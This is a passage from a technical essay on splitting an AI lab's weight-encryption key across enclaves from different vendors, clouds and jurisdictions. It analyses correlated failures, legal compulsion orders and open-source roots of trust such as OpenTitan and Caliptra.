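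Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that it matters whether programs fail on the same input, not whether their faults look alike. Some joint failures in their own experiment came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. They also noted that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

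The reply compares the failure rates from several experiments:

| Experiment | Programs | Average failure rate, one program | Average failure rate, three programs voting | Were failures independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | No |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | No |
| Kelly, UCLA | 18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | Not tested |

The NASA result is the most persuasive answer to the critics because one of them, John Kelly, took part and the teams used methods close to UCLA's. Kelly's earlier experiment is harder to compare because its 100 test cases may have been deliberately difficult.

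The critics had a fair point about scale, because the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment averaged 554 lines. Knight and Leveson also wrote that the result might not extend to other applications. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, Airbus used separately written software in its A320, A330 and A340. But Boeing decided against it for the 777, because keeping teams apart would have limited the conversations between engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one make of processor.

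### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain mathematically why programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. If two teams work independently, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

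P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ is defined as E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared mean. The variance added to it is never negative, and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In practice, two programs chosen this way will therefore fail together more often than independent programs would, even if the teams never spoke to each other.

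Suppose every program handles the same 90% of inputs correctly, and half of all programs fail on each of the other 10%. A program chosen at random then fails 5% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail 0.25% of the time, but they actually both fail 10% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of the time, ten times as often. When one program fails, the input must be one of the hard 10%, so the other program has a 50% chance of failing too.

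More versions don't always help either. With three programs and majority voting, the chance of failure on an input of difficulty θ is 3θ² − 2θ³. For θ = 0.6 this is 0.648, so voting makes failure slightly more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong.

The same formula applies to a key that any two of three enclaves can rebuild. An attack that works on 60% of enclave designs would expose that key about 65% of the time. If the key needed all three enclaves, the figure would be about 22%.

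### Building systems by different methods

Littlewood and Miller extended this model in 1989. Their *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* covers teams that use deliberately different methods, such as other programming languages or other kinds of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. On a given input, both programs fail with probability θ_A(x)·θ_B(x), and averaging over all inputs gives

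P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

In the next table, each method has trouble with 10% of inputs, and half of its programs fail on each of those inputs. Every program therefore fails on 5% of inputs, as in the earlier example.

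| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Covariance | Chance that both programs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of all inputs | 0.0225 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 0.01 | 1.25% |
| 1% | 0 | 0.25% |
| None | −0.0025 | 0% |

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) applies the same reasoning to hardware, with operating conditions in place of inputs. If one of two identical cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. Using pumps of two designs reduces this effect. Littlewood considers a negative covariance possible in theory but unlikely in practice.

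For enclaves, the "inputs" are attack techniques. Intel and AMD both have difficulty defending against an attacker who can reach the memory wires, so the covariance is positive for physical attacks. Their processors start up and manage memory in different ways, so attacks on those mechanisms overlap less. A lab choosing vendors should compare which attacks each one resists, because a third vendor with the same weakness as the first two adds little protection.

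A lab can also vary the software it runs on each chip. Cost used to discourage this, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models have made code cheap to write. If one model writes every version, it may repeat a misunderstanding in all of them, as the students did with angles. The lab would therefore need to test whether the versions fail together, rather than assume they differ.

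### Vulnerabilities that operating systems share

Studies of operating systems are more relevant to enclaves because they examine weaknesses that attackers can exploit. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues examined about 15 years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database for 11 operating systems (55 possible pairs). They counted the vulnerabilities that affected more than one system and found that several combinations shared few. They concluded that mixing operating systems may make a service more resistant to intrusions.

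This supports running a different operating system in each custodian. However, the result depends on which systems are combined, and a low count includes only reported flaws. A low count also doesn't rule out an attacker who has one flaw for each system.

### What a common cause does to the odds

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real enclave. Suppose a secret is split across three trust domains, all three shares are needed to rebuild it, and an attacker has a 0.1 chance of breaking each domain in a given period. If the breaks are independent, the chance of breaking all three in that period is 0.1³ = 0.001.

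Now suppose that a fifth of each domain's risk comes from one common cause, such as a technique that works on all three. The common cause then strikes with probability 0.02. When it doesn't, each domain still has a (0.1 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.082 chance of falling separately. The total is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

or about twenty times the independent figure, although each domain is exactly as safe as before.

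Reliability engineers call the common share of the risk the beta factor. Littlewood cites data on hardware systems in which it ranges from 0.07 to 0.4, and calls the evidence scanty. The table applies that range to the same three domains.

| Share of risk from a common cause | Attacker breaks at least two of three | Attacker breaks all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 7% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
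| 20% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 4.0% |

The stricter rule is still safer in every row, but its advantage shrinks from 28 times to less than 1.5 times. Adding vendors doesn't restore it. With a 2% chance of a common-cause failure, a fourth domain exposed to the same cause would lower the chance of a total loss only from 2.05% to 2.00%.

The estimates for an AI lab's custodians, which assumed a 5% yearly risk per vendor, change in the same way. If all three vendors share a fifth of that risk, the chance of losing a key that needs all three custodians rises from about 0.01% to 1%. The chance for a key that any two can release rises from 0.7% to about 1.5%.

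Littlewood also questions whether the beta factor stays constant as components improve. Fixing a vendor's ordinary bugs may not fix the weaknesses that vendors have in common, which would then make up a growing share of the remaining risk.

### From accidents to attackers

The experiments and models describe programs whose inputs arrive by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the input. If a condition defeats two enclaves, its rarity in normal use hardly matters, because the attacker can create it.

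Attackers also learn from each other. When a technique works on one vendor's enclaves, researchers try it on another vendor's, as happened with memory interposers. This makes successful attacks on different vendors' enclaves more correlated over time than accidental faults would be.

The attacker also doesn't need a single flaw that works in every enclave. In a voting system, two programs can fail on different inputs without causing harm, but an attacker can collect unrelated flaws over time and combine the shares they expose.

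However, defenders can patch enclaves and reshare the key between breaks, which has no equivalent in Knight and Leveson's experiment. To see how much this matters, suppose an attacker can reach three vendors' enclaves, needs all three shares, and has an independent 2% chance each month of finding a usable flaw in each vendor's product.

| Defence | Chance of losing the key within five years |
|---|---|
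| No resharing | 35% |
| Monthly resharing, and each flaw stays usable for a year | At most 11% |
| Monthly resharing, and each flaw stays usable for three months | Under 1% |
| Monthly resharing, and each flaw is usable only in the month the attacker finds it | 0.05% |

The risk in this example varies by a factor of about 700, even though the flaws are completely independent. How quickly vendors find and fix flaws can therefore matter as much as how correlated the flaws are. Resharing helps much less against physical attacks that no patch can fix.

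### Measuring the correlation between vendors

To estimate how often enclaves from different vendors are vulnerable together, researchers would need to know when the vendor introduced each flaw, when anyone first found it, and when cloud providers installed the fix. They would also need to know what access each attack requires, and whether anyone tried it on other vendors' products and failed.

With those records, they could count the days on which each vendor's enclaves were vulnerable to a given kind of attacker. If Intel's and AMD's enclaves were each vulnerable on 10% of days, and independently of each other, both would be vulnerable on about 1% of days. If both were vulnerable on 4% of days instead, the correlation would be (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.33. They should calculate this separately for remote hackers and people with physical access, since a single figure would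 hide the difference between them.

The published attacks allow only a crude test of independence. Of the eight attacks on SGX or SEV-SNP compared earlier for Signal's split, three affect both, and all three require physical access. But researchers choose their targets partly by what they can examine, as the Fabricked team did, and they seldom publish failed attacks.

Waiting for real breaks would take far too long. To show with 99% confidence that the chance of a joint break is below 2% per period, an operator would need about 228 periods without one, or 57 years if each period lasts three months. Butler and Finelli argue similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence in safety-critical software when the required failure rates are extremely low.

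A controlled trial would be faster. Several teams of security researchers could try to break enclaves from each vendor, with equal time and access for each, and report every success and failure. This would be the nearest equivalent to Knight and Leveson's experiment, but vendors would have to open their designs equally for the comparison to be fair.

The designers of SVR3 and Teedao relied on judgement instead. Connell and colleagues offer no measurements to support their assumption about simultaneous breaks. Xu and colleagues support theirs by citing a timeline of ten attacks, seven on Intel enclaves and three on AMD's. One of the AMD attacks exploited deterministic memory encryption. TEE.fail later used the same weakness against both vendors, although the timeline shows it only for AMD.

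## Spreading shares across cloud operators and countries

A dishonest employee or a single court order can defeat several enclaves at once, just as a shared flaw can. If one company runs every server that holds a share, either may expose all the shares, even if the chips come from different vendors.

### What a second operator adds

A second chip vendor protects against a flaw in one chip design, and a second operator protects against the people who look after the machines. The second operator has its own buildings, technicians, and administrators with separate accounts. It also has its own lawyers, who can challenge a government order before the company complies.

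Connell and colleagues consider three kinds of attacker in their analysis of Signal's SVR3. An external attacker, such as a hacker, tries to break in from outside. A cloud attacker controls the hardware in one company's data centres but not in another's. An internal attacker has taken over the organisation that deploys the service, and can start and stop machines in every cloud and change the software they run, but can't touch the hardware. Adding a second cloud operator stops the cloud attacker but not the internal one.

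### Orders to hand over data

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets the authorities demand data from companies that provide storage or computer processing. Since the CLOUD Act of 2018 extended it, a provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the country. Moving a share from an AWS data centre in Virginia to one in Frankfurt therefore doesn't put it out of the authorities' reach. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Publication of White Paper on the CLOUD Act* maintains that, under a long-standing principle, disclosure depends on jurisdiction over the company rather than the location of the data.

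The order can also be secret. Under the U.S. Code, a court can forbid a provider from telling anyone about a warrant, subpoena or order for as long as the court considers appropriate. A lab might never learn that an operator had handed over a share, so it should refresh its shares on a schedule instead of waiting for a warning.

If the enclave works, however, the operator can hand over only encrypted memory. According to JD Supra's *After a Year on the Books*, the CLOUD Act creates no new power to make providers decrypt data, though it doesn't stop them from doing so voluntarily. It's less clear whether a US court could order a cloud company to attack an enclave on its own server. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the government dropped the case before the courts settled whether it could demand such help.

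The European Union and China have comparable powers. EU rules on electronic evidence, which began to apply in August 2026, let judicial authorities in one member state order data directly from a provider in another, wherever the data is stored. The rules don't oblige the provider to decrypt it. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist intelligence work and keep it secret. The country's Data Security Law forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A custodian in China might therefore be able to resist an American order but not a Chinese one.

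### Orders to build access

Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a UK minister can order a telecommunications operator, including one outside the UK, to create a means of access in advance. The order, called a technical capability notice, needs a Judicial Commissioner's approval and can require the operator to remove "electronic protection applied by or on behalf of that operator". The authorities still need a warrant or other authorisation to obtain particular data.

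If a lab encrypts a share before sending it to a cloud, the cloud company did not apply that encryption. But the company turns on the server's memory encryption, so a government might argue that a notice can require the company to weaken that encryption. No public ruling settles the question.

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* also requires the company to comply with the notice and keep it secret unless the minister permits disclosure. A notice lasts two years unless the minister renews or changes it. Courts can enforce it against a company abroad only if it relates to certain powers, mainly interception and access to communications data.

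The best-known recipient is Apple, which received a notice from the UK government in January 2025 and withdrew its Advanced Data Protection feature from the UK the next month. The feature keeps the encryption keys for iCloud on users' own devices, so Apple can't read the data. Computer Weekly's *Home Office 'backdoor' seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users' data* describes a tribunal document, based on assumed facts, in which the notice's obligations covered iCloud users worldwide.

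After protests from Washington, the government issued a narrower notice that covered only British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's first challenge on 6 October 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Liberty (2026), a civil rights group with its own case, announced in August 2026 that Apple had filed a second complaint.

Ministers refused for almost two years to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected that policy and stated that the government had given Apple one (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and plans a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues, among other things, that the UK can't order interception abroad and that the Act doesn't let it dictate which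 security features a company offers (Digitec, *iCloud backdoor*).

An operator that held one share of a lab's key could face a similar notice and be unable to warn the lab. It might also withdraw the service, as Apple did. The government would then gain nothing, but the lab would lose a share and need enough remaining shares to continue.

### Three American clouds

Signal chose Azure, Google Cloud and AWS for SVR3. All three belong to American companies, and the main chip vendors are American too. The US government would need a separate order for each cloud, but one prosecutor could seek them all together, and secrecy orders could stop the companies from warning each other.

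Orders to different companies are therefore not independent events. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a government wants the key, and that each order then has an 80% chance of producing a usable share. Each company has a 1.6% yearly chance of giving up its share. If the three were independent, the chance of losing all of them would be 0.016³, or about 4 in a million. But all three depend on the same government's decision, so the chance is 0.02 × 0.8³, or about 1%, which is 2,500 times higher. (The percentages are invented.)

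### What a share abroad changes

A share held by a Swiss company with no business in the United States is harder for the US government to obtain. The government would normally have to request help under a mutual legal assistance treaty from the Swiss authorities, who could refuse. The lab can also refresh its shares while the request is pending. If the Swiss company then erases its old share, the US government can't combine the new one with American shares it collected earlier. It would have to collect the American shares again, or persuade the Swiss authorities at the start to have the old Swiss share preserved.

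Corporate ties can undo this protection. If the Swiss company has an American parent that can obtain its data, a US court may treat the data as within the parent's control. A foreign company without an American parent may also be covered, since the CLOUD Act, as the software industry body BSA notes, applies to any provider subject to US jurisdiction, wherever it is based.

Treaties weaken the protection further. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its members to have the power to compel providers in their territory to disclose data the providers control, wherever it is stored. The CLOUD Act also allows agreements under which US-based providers can answer foreign orders directly. According to HSF Kramer's *US DOJ issues white paper addressing CLOUD Act* (2019), these agreements impose no new duty on US companies to comply, and the older treaty route remains available. Placing a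 share abroad therefore slows compulsion and makes resistance more likely, but cooperating governments can still obtain the share.

### One organisation behind every cloud

If one organisation writes the code, signs the updates and pays all three cloud operators, a single order to that organisation could be enough, and a government may not need to approach the operators.

*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) starts with a developer who splits users' keys across ordinary virtual machines in several clouds. The developer still administers all the machines, so an attacker who steals the developer's credentials can recover every key.

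The obvious remedy is to have separate organisations run the servers. Mozilla did this for Firefox usage statistics, running one server while the non-profit Internet Security Research Group ran the other. But this takes a lot of coordination. The organisations had to debug and test together without a common release process. In a similar system, Meta needed months to bring in a new advertiser.

Dauterman and colleagues propose using different types of enclave instead, which one developer can rent without asking other organisations to run anything. A fixed program in each enclave controls updates:

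1. The developer installs the program together with a public key for checking signatures on later updates.
2. To change the service, the developer signs new code and sends it to every enclave.
3. The program checks the signature and adds a hash of the new code to a log from which nobody can remove entries.
4. It tells users about the change, then runs the new code in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which the code can't alter the log.
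5. Users compare the logs from all the enclaves and check the hash against the published source code.

Someone who steals the developer's cloud password can no longer read the servers' memory or change the code unnoticed. Producing one holder's part of a BLS signature took 15.8 milliseconds instead of 10.2, a modest slowdown caused mostly by the sandbox. However, Dauterman and colleagues tested their prototype on a single AWS server with one type of enclave, not the mixture of enclaves that their argument depends on.

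This design can protect against a corrupt administrator without requiring separate organisations, but it protects much less against a developer acting under orders. The developer can sign a harmful update, and the log would record only that the code had changed. Dauterman and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor could be very hard to detect in the published code. They suggest that developers of highly sensitive services might give up the ability to update them. But the developer then couldn't fix flaws either, which is a serious drawback because the design relies on patching one enclave before an attacker breaks the next.

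### Separate organisations and Juicebox

Like SVR3, Juicebox is an open-source system that lets people recover a key with a PIN. It spreads the work across several servers, which can run ordinary software or be hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices for storing keys). Its protection against a service provider depends on having different organisations run the servers or using modules the provider can't reprogram.

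The social network X uses Juicebox for its encrypted messages, but apparently runs all the servers itself instead of spreading them across separate organisations. *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging* (2025) quotes the protocol's designer, Nora Trapp, who found four servers, all at addresses belonging to X. Two were definitely ordinary software, and the other two appeared to use a software imitation of a security module. An engineering lead at X claimed that some of the devices were real modules, but X had published no evidence of this. If X can read what its servers hold, one legal order to X could be enough to recover a user's key, unless the user chose a strong password.

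Enclaves have an advantage here because attestation lets a phone check that a server uses AMD hardware. The phone has no comparable way to check that the server's operator is independent, so users have to rely on contracts and public statements. According to Trapp, the Juicebox project shut down more than a year before the post appeared, so nobody was actively maintaining the code.

### Public code and client-side checks

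Signal addressed the single-deployer problem in SVR3 by having the phone send its secret only to enclaves whose code the app accepts. This is a stronger protection than a log, because the phone can refuse a harmful version before sending it anything.

But Signal also writes the app, and Connell and colleagues state that SVR3 relies on Signal releasing trustworthy client code. They offer the app's public source as the safeguard. If a government forced Signal to publish an app that accepted a harmful enclave, outsiders could find the change by reading the source. If Signal instead sent altered apps to a few targets, someone would have to compare those apps with the published code to detect this. Both checks depend on someone doing them before many phones have installed the update.

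They also protect users from a service that is forced to act against them, which is a different problem from protecting an AI lab's weights. The lab owns the weights and can order its own machines to load them, so a government can order the lab to do the same. To resist such an order, the lab would have to give up its power to load the weights alone. If any two of three custodians can release the key, the lab could control the policy of at most one and leave the others to outside organisations that can refuse. The lab would then need outside consent each time it started a model, which brings back the coordination that Dauterman and colleagues wanted to avoid.

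### What outages cost

Needing several operators also means depending on them to stay online. Suppose each of three clouds is available 99.9% of the time, so that each is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If the key needs all three and outages are independent, the chance that it is unavailable at a given moment is

1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.0030

or about 26 hours a year. If any two are enough, the key is unavailable only when at least two clouds are down:

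3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

This is about 95 seconds a year. But the deployer can cause outages in all three clouds at once, for instance by installing a faulty update everywhere or letting a certificate expire. The last column shows the result if a tenth of each cloud's downtime comes from such a shared cause.

| Clouds needed | Yearly outage if independent | Yearly outage with a shared cause |
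|---|---|---|
| One cloud, no split | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| All three | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Any two of three | 95 seconds | 54 minutes |

The shared cause barely affects the all-three rule but makes outages under the any-two rule about 34 times as long. The lab can reduce this risk by updating one cloud at a time and waiting to see whether it keeps working. Even 26 hours of outages a year may be tolerable for a lab that needs the key only when it starts machines, because models already running are unaffected.

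The any-two rule is more convenient, but it lets a government rebuild the key with two orders instead of three. To prevent that, the lab has to count the shares in each country. If operators in one country hold g shares, that country's government can't rebuild the key as long as g ≤ t. The lab can still use the key after losing that country's operators as long as n − g ≥ t + 1.

Two countries can't satisfy both conditions. If the lab can rebuild the key without the first country, the second must hold at least t + 1 shares, which is enough for its government to rebuild the key too. The lab therefore needs at least three countries. The next table applies this to three custodians, assuming that no operator has a parent or business in another country on the list and that the governments don't cooperate.

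| Where the shares are | Rule | Can one government compel enough shares? | Does the key survive the loss of any one country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the US | Any two or all three | Yes | No |
| Two in the US, one in Switzerland | Any two | Yes, the US | No |
| Two in the US, one in Switzerland | All three | No | No |
| One each in the US, Switzerland and Japan | Any two | No | Yes |
| One each in the US, Switzerland and Japan | All three | No | No |

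The fourth layout resists compulsion of the operators and avoids long outages, but it narrows the choice of hardware. Only AWS offers Nitro enclaves, so the Swiss and Japanese operators would probably use Intel or AMD servers. TEE.fail and DDRop affect both, but an attacker would need physical access to servers in two countries to steal the shares that way.

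## Open-source roots of trust and RISC-V enclaves

A lab that wants a custodian independent of Intel, AMD and AWS could use a chip whose design anyone can read. Two open-source security designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, are used in commercial products. They are too small to run a language model, but a custodian only has to protect one share and do a little arithmetic with it. Enclaves for RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can use in its processors, are less mature.

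### What happens at power-on

A root of trust is the part of a device that starts first and provides the basis for trusting whatever runs after it. The specification from CHIPS Alliance (2024), the open-hardware group that hosts Caliptra, uses a method called DICE.

1. The root of trust runs a program from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture, and uses a secret stored in the chip's fuses.
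2. It checks the signature on its updatable firmware and computes a hash of it.
3. It combines the secret with the hash to derive a new secret, and from that a signing key.
4. The rest of the chip sends it measurements of the code and settings it starts with, including whether debugging is on.
5. When a verifier asks, it signs those measurements.

Because of the third step, altered firmware gets a different key, a protection that AMD's current attestation key lacks.

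Outsiders can read an open design's firmware and circuit logic, run the published tests, and look for mistakes or backdoors. They can also compile the firmware and compare its hash with a chip's measurements. But the chipmaker still has to turn the logic into a physical layout and add parts such as analog circuits. The CHIPS Alliance specification doesn't cover that work or security at the factory, so reading the design can't show whether a particular chip matches it.

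### OpenTitan

OpenTitan is a separate security chip. Google, the non-profit lowRISC, Western Digital and Giesecke+Devrient have led its development since 2018, according to heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025). The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the first version, and lowRISC maintains the project.

Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) promised that Nuvoton would supply the chip in larger volumes from spring 2025. In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that the chip was in Chromebooks on sale and would reach Google's data centres later that year. It did not name the Chromebook models. The project publishes its design, firmware, documentation and tests, and runs more than 40,000 tests every night.

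A lab would probably have to buy the chips and build its own custodian around them, since a Chromebook's chip is there to protect the Chromebook. OpenTitan has three advantages for this job:

- Its working memory and storage are on the chip, so there are no external memory wires for an interposer like those in TEE.fail and DDRop to tap.
- It has an accelerator for the large-number arithmetic that threshold decryption needs.
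- Its ownership-transfer feature gives the owner control over firmware updates, so the lab doesn't have to wait for Google or Nuvoton to sign them.

Speed is unlikely to matter. If OpenTitan took 119 milliseconds per decryption, as Myst's smartcards did, it could handle decryptions for a thousand restarting machines in about two minutes.

Checking requests is harder. Before using its share, a custodian has to check Intel, AMD or NVIDIA evidence from the serving machine, and the usual software for that is written for ordinary servers. If the lab runs the verifier on a server next to the chip, an attacker who takes over that server can get the chip to decrypt anything without stealing the share. The chip could instead require signed approvals from two separate verifiers, which takes only a few signature checks. They would have to differ from the verifiers the other custodians use, or they would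 become a shared weakness.

### Caliptra

Caliptra is a block of circuits that a company builds into its own processor, GPU or storage controller. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022, and its members publish the circuit design and firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) states that major technical decisions need a three-quarters vote of a committee of the founding companies, so no founder can make one alone.

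The complete version has about 1.6 million logic gates (Kelly, 2025, *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*), and cryptographic hardware takes up roughly 62% of the area. Version 2.1, from autumn 2025, added a scheme for protecting the encryption keys of storage drives.

A lab can't use Caliptra as a separate custodian, because an AMD processor that contains Caliptra still relies on AMD's memory encryption and AMD's other firmware. Caliptra could make that processor's attestation easier to check, but it doesn't add a fourth vendor.

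### Enclaves for RISC-V

Keystone, from researchers at Berkeley and MIT, relies on a standard RISC-V feature called physical memory protection. A small program called the security monitor runs at the processor's highest privilege level and sets registers that control which ranges of memory other software can reach. The monitor blocks access to the enclave's range while the operating system runs, then allows access to only that range while the enclave runs. The number of these registers limits how many enclaves a processor can protect at once.

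Penglai, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is designed to support thousands of enclaves. Its monitor keeps the page tables in a protected area and checks changes to them, so the operating system can't map an enclave's memory for itself. Penglai also uses a tree of hashes to detect altered memory, but it needs hardware that standard RISC-V processors lack.

CoVE is a RISC-V specification for confidential virtual machines, similar in approach to Intel TDX. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but a trusted module checks its requests, and the hardware keeps track of which pages are confidential.

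Xu and colleagues class Keystone as a research enclave rather than a commercial product. RISC-V development boards are easy to buy, and Keystone can run on some of them, but it's unclear whether anyone sells a server processor that supports CoVE. Although the RISC-V instruction set is open, a company can keep the design of its RISC-V processor secret.

A Keystone board holding a share would have more memory than OpenTitan and could run an ordinary verifier. However, basic Keystone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone with physical access might read the share from the memory chips. The board also can't prove remotely that it runs Keystone unless it has a protected key certified by someone trustworthy. For now, OpenTitan is the better choice for holding a share, and CoVE is worth reconsidering once server processors support it.

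### A quorum of four with one open device

Suppose the lab adds an OpenTitan device to its Intel, AMD and Nitro custodians. The table compares the old rule with two new ones. The percentages are again based on an independent 5% yearly risk for each custodian, and the outages are based on 99.9% availability for each. None of the rules protects weights that are already on a serving machine.

| | Any two of Intel, AMD and Nitro | Any three of the four | All four |
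|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that the key leaks | 0.7% | 0.05% | Under 0.001% |
| Yearly outage | 95 seconds | 3 minutes | 35 hours |
| Physical attack on both Intel and AMD | Exposes the key | Leaves the attacker one share short | Leaves the attacker two short |
| Orders that make Intel, AMD and AWS all give up their shares | Expose the key | Expose the key | Leave the government one share short |
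| Backdoor in the open device | Not applicable | Leaves the attacker two shares short | Leaves the attacker three short |
| One administrator controls every custodian's policy | Exposes the key | Exposes the key | Exposes the key |

The any-three rule (t = 2, n = 4) is the most useful because the fourth custodian lets the lab survive both an outage and a joint attack on Intel and AMD, such as TEE.fail or DDRop. With only three custodians, the lab had to choose which of the two to protect against.

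The open device doesn't have to be as secure as the others for this to work. If its share leaked on the first day, the attacker would still need two of the other three, as under the old rule. If the device had a 20% yearly risk instead of 5%, the chance of losing the key would be about 0.16%, still less than a quarter of the old figure. An unreliable device would also add little downtime, because the other three custodians can release the key without it. At 99% availability, it would raise the yearly outage to about 17 minutes.

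Protection against US orders is weaker because three American companies hold enough shares to meet the any-three rule. The all-four rule fixes this only if the device and its operator are beyond the reach of US orders, and it lets any single outage stop a release. Nuvoton is based in Taiwan, which helps against an order to the chipmaker, but the operator's location matters more because a government could order the operator to use the share.

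If the AMD custodian runs in Google Cloud, Google also has a role in both groups, because it leads OpenTitan's development and would have physical access to the AMD server. The lab can avoid most of this overlap by reviewing and signing the device's firmware itself and renting the AMD server elsewhere.

Using the open device in Xu and colleagues' four-node committee would help less. Any two members can rebuild a secret, so a joint attack on Intel and AMD would still succeed.

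### Flaws in the open designs

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) found 26 vulnerabilities in an early version of Caliptra, all of which the developers addressed before publication. More have turned up since then.

The flaw most relevant to attestation became public in August 2026. NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) describes it as a flaw in the read-only program of Caliptra 2.1.0 and 2.1.1. During a firmware update, this program checks the new firmware in shared memory and then copies it into the memory it runs from. The program did not verify that the firmware was in the approved area. An attacker who already controlled a neighbouring controller could therefore give the program an address the attacker could still write to, and swap the firmware between the check and the copy. Attestation would still report the hash of the original firmware. Caliptra's developers rated the flaw as medium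 severity because the attacker has to compromise the controller first. But nobody can rewrite the read-only program in a finished chip, so the chip's maker would have to block the attack some other way.

Two other flaws affect versions 2.0 and 2.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes a debugging permission meant for one device that can work on another, but only if both devices already share the same unlocking authority. OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) describes an encryption function that, when used in a certain way, leaves the first batch of data out of its integrity check. A custodian that stored its share using that function might not notice if someone altered the share.

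The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested engineering samples and production chips of OpenTitan with power measurements, electromagnetic pulses and lasers. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes the methods but doesn't list the weaknesses found. The institute's announcement, *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, mentions several hardening measures that will benefit future chips, which suggests that some may be missing from those already sold. The institute did this work with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, but it helped publish the test tools, so other laboratories can repeat the experiments.

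### When several vendors use the same component

Caliptra's developers want every company to use the same code. Writing for Microsoft, Bryankel argues in *Caliptra 2.1* (2025) that consistency lets engineers concentrate on hardening one design. But when a key is split across several vendors' chips, a component they all share creates a new common cause of failure.

Suppose each of three vendors has its own root of trust, with an independent 2% yearly chance of a flaw that exposes its custodian's share. If any two of the three custodians can release a key, that key has about a 0.12% yearly chance of leaking. If all three vendors used the same root of trust, one flaw could expose all three shares, so a flaw in the shared design would have to be about 17 times less likely than a flaw in each separate design to keep the risk the same.

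On a serving machine, by contrast, sharing a design lowers the risk, because a flaw in either the CPU or the GPU exposes the weights. Two separate designs with a 2% risk each give a total risk of about 4%, while one shared design with the same risk gives 2%. A lab could therefore use Caliptra in both the CPUs and GPUs of its serving machines and still limit how many of its custodians rely on it.

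Something similar has already happened with TPMs. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists vulnerabilities from 2026 in reference code that AMD did not write but had to patch in its products. One of them could let a local attacker with high privileges falsify attestation keys.

How far Caliptra has spread among the vendors that matter for a split is less clear:

| Company | Public evidence of adoption |
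|---|---|
| AMD | Founder, with a commitment to use it in server processors |
| Google and Microsoft | Founders, with a commitment to use it in their own cloud chips |
| NVIDIA | Founder, with no named product |
| Intel | Has a speaker listed for a Caliptra-related conference session, which is not a commitment |
| AWS | Not a founder, and no commitment in the specification |
| ASPEED, Axiado and ScaleFlux | Named products |

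The named products that use Caliptra are supporting chips. ServeTheHome reports that ASPEED's AST2700, which lets administrators manage a server remotely, includes it. Axiado offers it as an option in its control chips, and ScaleFlux claims to have the first SSD controller with Caliptra, according to TechPowerUp. Around the end of 2025, ABI Research expected adoption to accelerate in 2026 (*How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*). CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists the Intel speaker in its guide to the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit.

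On this evidence, the Intel, AMD and Nitro custodians don't yet share Caliptra, but the AMD custodian could later share it with others. OpenTitan isn't fully separate from Caliptra. Google says engineers are adapting OpenTitan's circuits for Caliptra, and lowRISC helps to test both designs. The lab should ask each vendor which root of trust a chip contains, and which version, and treat all custodians that share a root of trust as a single trust domain holding no more than t shares.

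### Checking the chip itself

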